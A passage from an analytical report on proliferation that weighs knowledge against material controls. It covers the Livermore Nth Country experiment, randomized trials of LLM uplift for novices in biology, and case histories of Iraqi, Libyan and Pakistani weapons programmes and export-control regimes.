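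Fairness is a harder question than he allowed, because controls on goods are open to the same complaint. The NPT itself divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and Harris reports that many developing countries see controls on dual-use technology as a thinly veiled attempt to deny it to them. But a seller can make the sale of goods conditional on how they are used. A state can buy a reactor, for example, if it lets inspectors check what it does with it. Inspectors cannot check what a graduate does with general knowledge, so a government that fears misuse can only refuse to teach, and it will usually decide whom to refuse by nationality.

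One reply is to judge states by their conduct, as the IAEA does when it inspects some countries more intensively than others. The IAEA calls this "differentiation without discrimination", but Acton reports that its critics seem to regard any differentiation as discrimination, and Russia and many non-aligned states have objected loudly. A list of countries whose students may not study certain subjects would face the same suspicion and be harder to defend, because inspection still lets a country have its reactor, while the list would deny students the subject altogether.

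The consultants of 1946 had a better reply, though they never framed it as one. Their plan would have reserved research on atomic explosives for an authority with staff from all nations, and barred every government, including the American one, from doing it alone. Such a rule restricts knowledge without ranking peoples. It has to be narrow, covering work on weapons and leaving the rest of physics free, and it requires the strongest states to give up what they want others to forgo. According to Harris, the five states that had nuclear weapons when the NPT was concluded were unwilling to give them up, and their design work stayed secret and national.

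## Experiments on whether knowledge is the missing input

The case for controlling materials assumes that a capable group could work out a weapon design from published sources. An American weapons laboratory tested this assumption in the 1960s. More recently, researchers have run similar tests in biology to find out whether advice from an AI model lets people do work they could not do with a search engine.

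### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts worried that an unknown number of states might follow France and build the bomb, which they called the "Nth country problem". In May 1964 the laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore began paying new physics PhDs to play the part of such a country. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could do using only unclassified material.

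Three physicists took part, two of whom stayed to the end. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) contain the rules. The physicists had to design an explosive with a "militarily significant" yield, a few of which would give a small nation substantial influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but had to avoid classified information. Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because a weapons designer's raised eyebrow might have told them that they were on the right track.

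The laboratory expected the job to take a year, but it took three man-years, and the team held a "hypothetical test" of the final design in April 1967. Nobody built the device, so experienced designers judged it on paper. The physicists did not learn the result until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the report, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". A State Department notice called the result a workable design. The government still withholds the technical conclusions, so outsiders know the outcome from short official descriptions and from what participants later told journalists.

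The experiment left out most of what a real programme has to do. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, workshops and a production complex. An appendix to their report calls the production of fissile material the major expense, and estimates that the plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Nobody had to obtain the material or machine a part, so the experiment covers only the design, one of the three things in the earlier numerical illustration.

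Even as a test of design, the experiment had only one team and no comparison group. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The team also knew from the start that a bomb could work, and censors have blacked out the section of their report on possible security leaks. The result supports only the narrow claim that, by the mid-1960s, published knowledge was enough for a few very good physicists to produce a credible design on paper. It is weak evidence of what ordinary people could do with the same library, and Frank thought understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints.

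### A randomized trial in a real laboratory

In biology, where materials are harder to control, lack of skill may be the bigger obstacle. AI developers and governments worry that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make up for it. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That result does not establish the models' uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with them than without them.

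*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to measure this in the laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

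Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a virus in cells, and measuring RNA. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

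The preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

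There were some hints of a benefit on individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence than its significance suggests, because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment and is one of many comparisons. The model group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

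Because so few people finished, the team also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that novices are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with an LLM as with the internet alone, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28% would succeed with an LLM, and the interval runs from 15% to 52%. The team put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. That seems a fair reading of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

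An earlier, much smaller trial took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure for getting bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the model group succeeded, as did one person in the internet-only group. If the model had made no difference, chance would still put at least three of the four successes in the model group about a quarter of the time.

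After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three for the internet group, but they also say that only one more person passed on the second attempt, which would bring the total to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers call the study a pilot and claim only that its results are consistent with uplift. They recommend careful observation of how people use the models. Such observation in this study showed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

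### Trials done only at a computer

Trials in which people write answers or plans at a computer are cheaper, and most of the recent ones have found larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered many questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people who could program typically did one long task each, either with or without models. With models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline.

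The critical essay *Novice Uplift?* puts the underlying rates at about 5% and 17%, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. Ten people supplied the answers on six of the eight sets, and who those ten were may matter a good deal. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the comparison with them harder to interpret.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar effect. Non-experts who used leading models to write a procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", but odds and probability differ. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible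 procedure, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the model group did, which is 2.7 times the probability.

AISI scored such procedures on a ten-point scale, then tested some of them in a laboratory. This is good evidence that some of them can work, but it does not show that the novices who wrote them could have carried them out. Transformer also quotes AISI as saying that novices with access to models could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. The *Trends Report* gives no success rates for a comparison group in those studies, so the claim cannot be compared with the results of the Active Site trial.

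Developers run such trials themselves because the results help them decide which safeguards a model needs. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to plan the stages of a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. The model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND, an American think-tank, ran a trial that year with 36 experts, students and novices, and also found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model.

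Trials with newer models have shown more uplift. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own 2025 trials, which contributed to its stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4. They also point out that earlier studies were very small, with perhaps eight to ten people. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, who scored 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% with only the internet. Graders found flaws in even the best plans and called none fully viable. Anthropic has an interest in the results of tests on its own product, though that interest would seem to favour finding no danger.

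### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The same generation of models quadrupled novices' accuracy at a computer but made no clear difference to what they finished in a laboratory. This is partly because a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, gives the model well-formed questions that experts have written in technical language. A novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues think many novices lacked the background to do so.

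Even when the task is done at a computer, novices get less from a model than it can provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores from a virology test of 322 troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices using models averaged 28%, and recent models on their own scored 55 to 61%. If a model alone does twice as well as a person using it, the person is probably overruling good answers or asking poor questions. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did no better with their cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

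Some of the help participants lacked was with physical technique. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, which makes sense for someone who has to see what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Many people took the trial as proof that this kind of tacit knowledge, learned by practice or demonstration, is the real barrier.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, dispute this using the participants' own records. Their team, from the non-profit SecureBio and from RAND, re-examined the task of joining pieces of DNA. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method, which requires only reading and computing. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were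 right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used a wrong method. That left 29 people whose results could depend on their lab skills, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate at the bench step was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who chose correctly were probably also more careful workers. Even so, it suggests that a good part of the failures came from bad advice rather than a lack of bench skills. The trial's researchers agree that the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. One of them, Joe Torres, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

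Errors of this kind matter more in a laboratory than on a test. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a novice follows it through ten steps that all have to be right, the novice succeeds only about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). If the model improves to 95%, the novice's chance rises to about 60%. The example is too simple, because real people notice some mistakes and try again, as the Active Site participants could. But it suggests that a model's help in the laboratory could stay barely detectable while its test scores climb, and then increase quite quickly.

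Builders of newer tests acknowledge that the tests measure only part of the job. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests planning for the same sort of DNA work, states that it does not directly measure whether models improve results at the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that charts and images chosen for scientific papers are clearer than a laboratory's everyday data.

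Choosing what to do next seems to be a separate weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each for the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that the model had the relevant knowledge but had failed to use it. However, the graders took the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, and a sensible scientist might have chosen differently.

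Computer tests can also understate what models do. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three real runs worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the real laboratory they kept giving it the error messages until the instructions ran. A robot also does the handwork for a novice, which matters when interpreting any trial in which hand skill is the obstacle, though few people have access to such a machine.

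### What a null result can rule out

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends heavily on how many people succeed without help, and almost everybody overestimated that number for the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) before the results were known. The table compares the groups' median predictions with the trial team's planning figures.

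| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the trial team when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Forecast by superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Forecast by all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Based on its planning figures, the team needed about 75 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the real success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 to pass the usual test of significance.

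The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it says little about whether they gave a moderate benefit. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. It would need only about 65 per group to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, which one of the trial's authors gives as an example of a worrying result in a post for METR. He estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, and thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. He proposes running a new trial about twice a year.

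One practical reason to repeat the 2025 trial is that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models they examined no longer make several of the errors that caused participants to fail in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but their evidence is how models answer old questions, and the 2025 trial showed that good answers can be a poor predictor of whether people finish the work.

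The trial also tested only novices. They have the most to learn, but models might help experts more at the bench, because a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills. No published trial has tested this. On the other hand, the Active Site participants had an easier task than someone working alone would, because they received a working laboratory and all their materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project. The Livermore physicists were likewise allowed to assume that this part of the problem was solved.

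Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after sharing the results, and 65 responded. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the trial were repeated, they expected 7% of the group using models to finish the central tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% finished with models and 5% without.

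## Case histories of weapons programmes and their suppliers

Real weapons programmes have had to buy, build or steal the plants and materials that the experiments supplied or assumed. According to *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013), about two dozen countries pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the half-century before 2013, and almost all of them depended heavily on foreign supplies. The programmes of Iraq, Libya and Pakistan are among the best documented. Exporting governments tightened their rules after several of these programmes were discovered.

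### Iraq's chemical weapons

Iraq's army opened a small laboratory near Baghdad in 1971 to learn how to make chemical warfare agents. A state institute started building four production plants in the desert in 1975, but work stopped when the institute closed in 1978. The large programme began in 1981, when Iraq was losing ground to Iran's much bigger army. By the end of 1984 it had produced hundreds of tonnes of agent and supplied the armed forces with several thousand filled munitions.

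UNMOVIC, the second of the two United Nations commissions that inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, published its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* in 2006. The summary reports that Iraq's chemists learned the basic technology from training at foreign institutions, open publications, patents and international conferences. They generally copied known foreign methods, but had to work out in their own laboratories what the publications left out. During the war with Iran they never made agent pure enough to keep in reserve. The impurity mattered little, because Iraq meant to fire its weapons soon after filling them.

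Iraq could not make the equipment or precursors for its chemical weapons. About 95% of the precursors came from abroad, and foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not as weapons plants. Inspectors counted more than 200 foreign suppliers of major items across the chemical, biological and missile programmes. Only some of these suppliers knew what their goods were for.

In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum, an American company, sold a large consignment of a mustard gas precursor that went to Iraq. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation Mechanisms Behind the Imhausen/Rabta Affair*, reports that the company had seen documents naming Baghdad as the destination. Belgium had no export controls on chemicals then, and nobody had yet reported chemical attacks. Iraq said it wanted the chemical for agriculture. A company vice-president later told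 a parliamentary committee that farm-chemical firms often placed orders of that size, but the head of pesticide research at a US government centre doubted that agriculture used the chemical at all. Even under a licensing system, an official would have had to decide between conflicting opinions like these.

Phillips stopped its deliveries in 1984, when it learned that Iraq was using mustard gas, although no law yet required it to stop. When the Belgian press exposed the sale in 1986, the junior minister for the environment answered the first question in parliament, because the factory's production licence was based on environmental standards. The economics minister told a member of the European Parliament that the chemical's abbreviation stood for a different compound, which was not on the warning list and needed no licence. About a year and a half earlier, Belgium had restricted exports of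 the chemical Phillips actually sold.

In early 1984 the United Nations reported its findings on Iraq's chemical weapons and the trade behind them, according to the Australia Group's own history, and several countries introduced export licences for certain chemicals that April. Their rules differed in scope and application, and buyers soon tried to exploit the differences, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. Australia proposed that the countries harmonise their rules, and the Australia Group first met in Brussels in June 1985.

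The new controls hampered Iraq's weapons programmes but did not stop them. Iraq acknowledged to the inspectors that the controls had caused shortages of precursors and equipment in the late 1980s, and the biological programme failed to buy the main equipment for a dedicated production plant. But Iraq moved much of its purchasing to countries that had not yet adopted or enforced them. The biological programme used equipment that Iraqi civilian facilities had imported earlier for legitimate work, and it took over a vaccine plant that a foreign contractor had built. An export licence by itself does not prevent a change of use years after the sale.

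UNMOVIC concluded that export licensing had "significantly slowed down and limited" Iraq's buying without ending it. Iraq's declared output of mustard agent still rose from 240 tonnes in 1984, the year the first licences came in, to 899 tonnes in 1987. It declared making about 3,850 tonnes of all agents between 1981 and 1991 and using more than 101,000 chemical munitions in combat. These figures are not proof that the controls failed, because Iraq already had plants running by 1984 and the amount it would have made with free access to suppliers cannot be worked out from them. The inspectors thought that export controls needed support from a system for reporting sales of dual-use goods to Iraq and from on-site checks.

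The controls probably also encouraged Iraq to make its own precursors. It began several projects to do so after 1988, but the war of 1991 interrupted them. Iraq had other reasons to want independence from foreign suppliers, but the shortages must have strengthened them. If the projects had succeeded, the control lists would have constrained the programme much less.

### Libya's plant at Rabta

Iraq assembled its programme from chemicals and equipment bought from many firms, whereas Libya came closer to buying a finished plant. According to NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview*, Libya began building three chemical weapons facilities in the mid to late 1980s and presented the first, at Rabta, south of Tripoli, as a pharmaceuticals factory called Pharma 150. Firms from a dozen countries, led by the West German company Imhausen-Chemie, worked on the Rabta plant (Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble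 Building the Most Deadly Weapons*). They supplied expertise as well as equipment.

The Australia Group began by controlling precursors, so its early controls did not cover a chemical plant or the engineering behind it. Its members began licensing dual-use equipment and related technology later in the 1980s, and Brockmann credits the exposure of Rabta with a significant strengthening of controls. Under the group's guidelines, as published in 2005, a government should not defeat the purpose of the guidelines by transferring a whole plant designed to make a chemical or biological agent. That clause closely matches the Rabta sale, though the guidelines do not cite the sale as the reason for it.

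West Germany was slow to act even after its ally the United States had warned it. Its foreign intelligence service had believed for more than five years that Libya was making chemical weapons with German equipment at another site, Abu Kammash. The service withdrew that assessment in October 1988, as the dispute over Rabta was intensifying. Zanders says one can only speculate about how much this mistake made the government hesitate. American accusations also carried less weight because the United States had bombed Tripoli in 1986 and had an evident quarrel with Libya. In January 1989, frustrated by German inaction, the United States made the dispute public a few days before an international conference on chemical weapons in Paris.

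West Germany and Belgium, where another firm in the affair was based, then held inquiries and drafted new laws. In March 1990 Zanders saw signs of growing resistance to the laws in both countries. The Rabta case exposed two weaknesses, and a longer control list could fix only one of them, because a government also has to believe the intelligence about a buyer and be willing to act against its own firms.

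Libya did obtain chemical agent. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks arms proliferation, called this the country's only success in the field and attributed it to the lower technical challenge. Libya had hired foreign specialists for its missiles too. A West German rocket company carried out test flights there in 1980 but withdrew the next year under pressure from its government, and the engineers who stayed achieved little. During the 2011 uprising, Zanders's *Uprising in Libya* described the remaining chemical stock as mustard agent in sealed bulk containers, with no systems to deliver it.

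### Pakistan's centrifuges

Many countries with a chemical industry can make chemical weapons. Enriching uranium was much harder in the 1970s, and only a few countries knew how to do it with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its isotopes. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, the enrichment consortium. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, he copied blueprints for Urenco's centrifuges, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). He returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the enrichment programme, which had working centrifuges by 1978.

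The nuclear regimes of the time had no measures against this. Urenco's designs were secret, so the public-domain exemption played no part, and the supplier regimes do not cover security inside companies. Pakistan also gained Khan's experience in the industry and his contacts in its European supply chain, which the blueprints alone could not have provided. Albright and colleagues think that access to another country's classified information helped almost every recent seeker of nuclear weapons, and in Pakistan's case one employee provided that access.

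The programme then had to buy its parts, most of which were not on the control lists. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, relies largely on British government files that the national archives have since opened. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be buying inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors in lifts and many other machines. Some kinds also suit centrifuges. British officials worked out from the inquiries that Pakistan was planning to enrich uranium, but the inverters were not yet controlled, so no one could lawfully stop the sale.

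Officials called such items the "grey area". One described the difficulty of finding a balance. If Britain treated every export as though the buyer wanted it for a weapon, it would harm its own industry, but if it accepted every reasonable explanation, some goods would reach weapons programmes. In October 1978 an official in the Department of Trade still doubted that controls would work and worried that they would damage ordinary trade. He accepted them because he saw no other practicable way to stop the export of inverters. He assumed that Britain would refuse a licence only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be.

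Britain then asked other governments to do the same. It approached five countries it believed made the devices and six more that might. It did not approach several others that could have made them, including the Soviet Union, India, China and Brazil. In the Soviet case, officials feared that Moscow would exploit the request and that Pakistan might move closer to the Soviet Union. Some countries introduced controls over the following years, each in its own way. In 1981 Britain also proposed joint controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee. The committee could consider only items made specially for nuclear use, so the measures that followed did little to control dual-use items.

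Stewart blames much of the delay on the NSG's failure to meet between 1978 and 1991. France would not make sales conditional on inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities, the United States had turned to other forums, and governments let the meetings lapse instead of working on the problems they could have solved. Britain would certainly have found it easier to persuade a dozen governments at a single meeting. But Stewart also reports that the group met until September 1977, more than a year after Britain first received information about the inverters, and never seriously discussed the grey area. Britain also hesitated for two years over its own controls. A standing forum might have shortened the delay, but it would not have removed the commercial doubts or the mistrust of the Soviet Union.

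The suppliers did stop one large sale. France had contracted to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which could have separated plutonium for weapons, and in March 1977 it told Pakistan that it would cancel. The published guidelines called only for restraint in such sales, and France acted after American pressure. The American campaign focused on reprocessing in these years, while Pakistan was buying parts for enrichment. Either plutonium or highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb, so blocking one route was of limited use while the other stayed open. Pakistan had begun its enrichment work before France cancelled the plant, so the cancellation cannot have caused the turn to enrichment. But it left Pakistan dependent on enrichment, which the lists covered less well than reprocessing.

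Khan's plant produced the fuel for Pakistan's first nuclear bomb, according to Wood and colleagues. Nobody has measured how much the later, piecemeal controls slowed the plant. They came too late to affect the first working machines, which were running by the year Britain decided to control its inverters.

### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 combined open literature, imported goods and hired foreign specialists. The specialists' contribution is clearest in the centrifuge work, which began in secret in the summer of 1987 and went badly at first. Several disaffected German engineers then helped Iraq build a modified version of an old Urenco design, which Iraq tested shortly before the war of January 1991. Khan had also offered to sell Iraq centrifuge parts and blueprints, but the Iraqis feared a trap and declined.

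Iraq went from a first attempt to a tested centrifuge in about three and a half years, close to Pakistan's pace. But a single centrifuge enriches very little uranium and a plant needs many linked together, so Iraq was still some way from having material for a bomb by this route. The war and the inspections that followed it, rather than export controls, ended the programme.

The controls did not cover Iraq's purchases of dual-use goods, which were not yet listed. They also did not cover the engineers' advice, because the 1978 definition of technology did not include help given in person. A government could still forbid such help under its own law, but the regime did not call for this. The later definition would cover the engineers' work if it concerned a listed item.

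Governments knew little of the programme until 1991. The discoveries prompted NSG members to meet in The Hague that March, for the first time in fourteen years, and set up a working group on dual-use exports. The group met four times in nine months, and members had reached consensus on the new list by February 1992.

Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, denied that Iraq had revealed the dual-use problem. He credited the war only with the support that made an early agreement possible. British files support his account, showing that officials had been writing about the grey area since the 1970s. Other things had also changed by 1991. The Cold War was over, and the Western countries' joint committee on exports to communist states was dropping some nuclear items from its list, which left a gap. France, whose objections had done most to stall the group, was about to join the NPT. Iraq's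 programme made agreement urgent, but that might not have been enough without the other changes.

### Libya buys from the Khan network

Pakistan began as a buyer of centrifuge technology. Khan later sold old centrifuge parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya on the black market. Pakistan did not belong to the NSG, and Khan's network would not have applied for export licences.

His sales also weakened one of the conditions that make an input controllable, a small number of suppliers. In the early 1970s a government that wanted this type of centrifuge had to deal with a handful of advanced countries. A single theft and a working programme then added a supplier that none of them controlled. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to maintain export controls and criminalize proliferation by private actors. Wood and colleagues called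 the resolution important but imperfect, and hard for poor countries to carry out.

Libya had the money, designs and components, but it never built a working enrichment plant. On 19 December 2003 it renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a joint statement with Britain and the United States (Hart and Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*). It agreed to let international inspectors verify this, and most of the centrifuge equipment went to the United States.

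Iran bought from the same network and received its first blueprints and components in 1987. It tested its first complete group of linked centrifuges in April 2006, nineteen years later, having suspended the work for part of that time. Pakistan, whose programme had a director from the industry, needed about three years to get its first machines working. The milestones are not quite the same, and Iran's programme may have had less money or urgency for much of the time, but the countries with experienced people moved quickly, while the two that relied on bought parts and drawings moved slowly or failed. Libya received the goods it bought, so a lack of skill is a likelier explanation for its failure than export controls.

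| Programme | Knowledge it had | Goods it had | What the controls stopped or missed | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, chemical | Foreign training, publications and patents, tested in its own laboratories | Foreign-designed plants; about 95% of precursors imported | None until 1984; later controls caused shortages | Mass production and use in war |
| Libya, chemical | Expertise of Western firms | A plant that the firms helped to build | Early Australia Group controls covered precursors, not plants | Mustard agent in bulk |
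| Pakistan, nuclear | Copied Urenco designs and a director who had worked there | Mostly unlisted dual-use parts | France cancelled a reprocessing plant; the lists missed the parts | Working centrifuges by 1978, and later a bomb |
| Iraq, nuclear | Open literature and German engineers | Unlisted dual-use goods | Missed the goods and advice given in person | A centrifuge tested just before the 1991 war |
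| Libya, nuclear | Blueprints from the Khan network | Components from the Khan network | The seller was outside the regimes | No working enrichment plant; gave up in 2003 |

### What the record leaves out

A case history can trace one sale from the supplier to the weapons plant and show which rule should have applied. One well-documented sale is enough to prove that a list had a gap, so case histories have helped the regimes revise their lists. They are much weaker evidence of how many programmes the lists have prevented, or of how long the lists delayed the others.

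Records are poor even for well-known weapons programmes. In Iraq, the United Nations had inspection rights that no earlier body had held. Yet in 1999 its first inspection commission was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's foreign purchases (UN). UNMOVIC reported in 2006 that it could not clarify several important points because suppliers and their governments would not disclose the help they had given. The countries that gave the most help have the most reason to withhold this information. In Libya's case, details of the Khan network emerged only in 2004, and Hart and Kile note that these details gave outsiders a new basis for judging what governments had earlier believed. After Qaddafi fell, the new authorities declared chemical munitions that his government had hidden from inspectors, who had been visiting since 2004.

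Intelligence about uninspected programmes is even less reliable. In 1989 the Central Intelligence Agency repeated its estimate that as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons. Zanders found little certainty about which countries these were. Many of the claims came from leaked American documents, at a time when the US government was seeking support for new chemical weapons of its own. The German mistake over Abu Kammash shows that an agency can be wrong about a named site for years.

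The case histories also seldom include refused exports, because governments share notices of refusal with one another in confidence. Historians mostly know about sales that went through, usually because a scandal or a war exposed them. A government that gave up the idea of a weapons programme because the parts looked too hard to get probably left no record.

Suppose that twenty governments consider starting a weapons programme, export controls deter twelve of them, and eight go ahead, six of which are eventually discovered. Now suppose instead that only eight governments were ever interested, the controls deterred none of them, and the same six were discovered. In both cases historians would study six programmes and find that all six had managed to buy what they needed. Their histories would be the same even though the controls prevented twelve programmes in the first case and none in the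 second.

The programmes that come to light may also be unusual. Orders, shipments and bank transfers leave traces in several countries, and UNMOVIC found that purchases could reveal a programme even when the buyer worked hard to conceal it. British officials similarly inferred Pakistan's intentions from its purchases of inverters. A programme that imports a great deal is therefore easier to find than one that makes its own equipment, so the true share of nuclear programmes that relied on foreign supplies may be lower than the "nearly all" that Albright and colleagues found. Historians may also underrate what a programme learned from a visiting engineer or a student who came home, because knowledge leaves fewer traces than goods.

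The evidence on Iraq's chemical programme is the least affected by this bias, because after Iraq lost the war, inspectors could search its ministries and laboratories and interview the programme's staff. They found that the programme had been short of both goods and know-how.

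## Comparative and statistical studies of supply controls

Case histories alone cannot establish how much foreign supply matters in general, so researchers have also compared many countries. Some have traced how a group of countries developed one technology. Others have used statistical models covering nearly every country since 1945, including the great majority that never tried to make a bomb, to test whether countries with foreign help were more likely to get one.

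### Twenty histories of the centrifuge

R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, asked whether a country could build a basic 1960s-type gas centrifuge without foreign help or export-controllable materials. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, examined the machine's requirements, the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, and formerly secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the work covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

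Kemp concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and Kemp thought that many or most developing countries could now muster the same resources. The basic machine has stayed the same since the 1960s, while machine tools, industrial skill and access to information have improved almost everywhere. He thought technology was a real barrier at first, but that this barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

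If Kemp is right, export controls no longer block a centrifuge programme or give warning of it. British officials guessed what Pakistan was doing because it was trying to buy inverters, but a country that makes its own parts sends no such inquiries. He adds that centrifuge plants are very hard to detect by other means.

Fourteen of the twenty countries succeeded, which is a high rate, but all twenty had chosen to try, and they included Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries. Applying the result to "nearly all" states is an extrapolation, and it is weakest for the poor and badly governed countries that worry exporters most. A country with a working centrifuge must also still build an enrichment plant and then a weapon. Many of the countries wanted only the option of building a bomb, so they probably faced much less foreign obstruction than Iran did.

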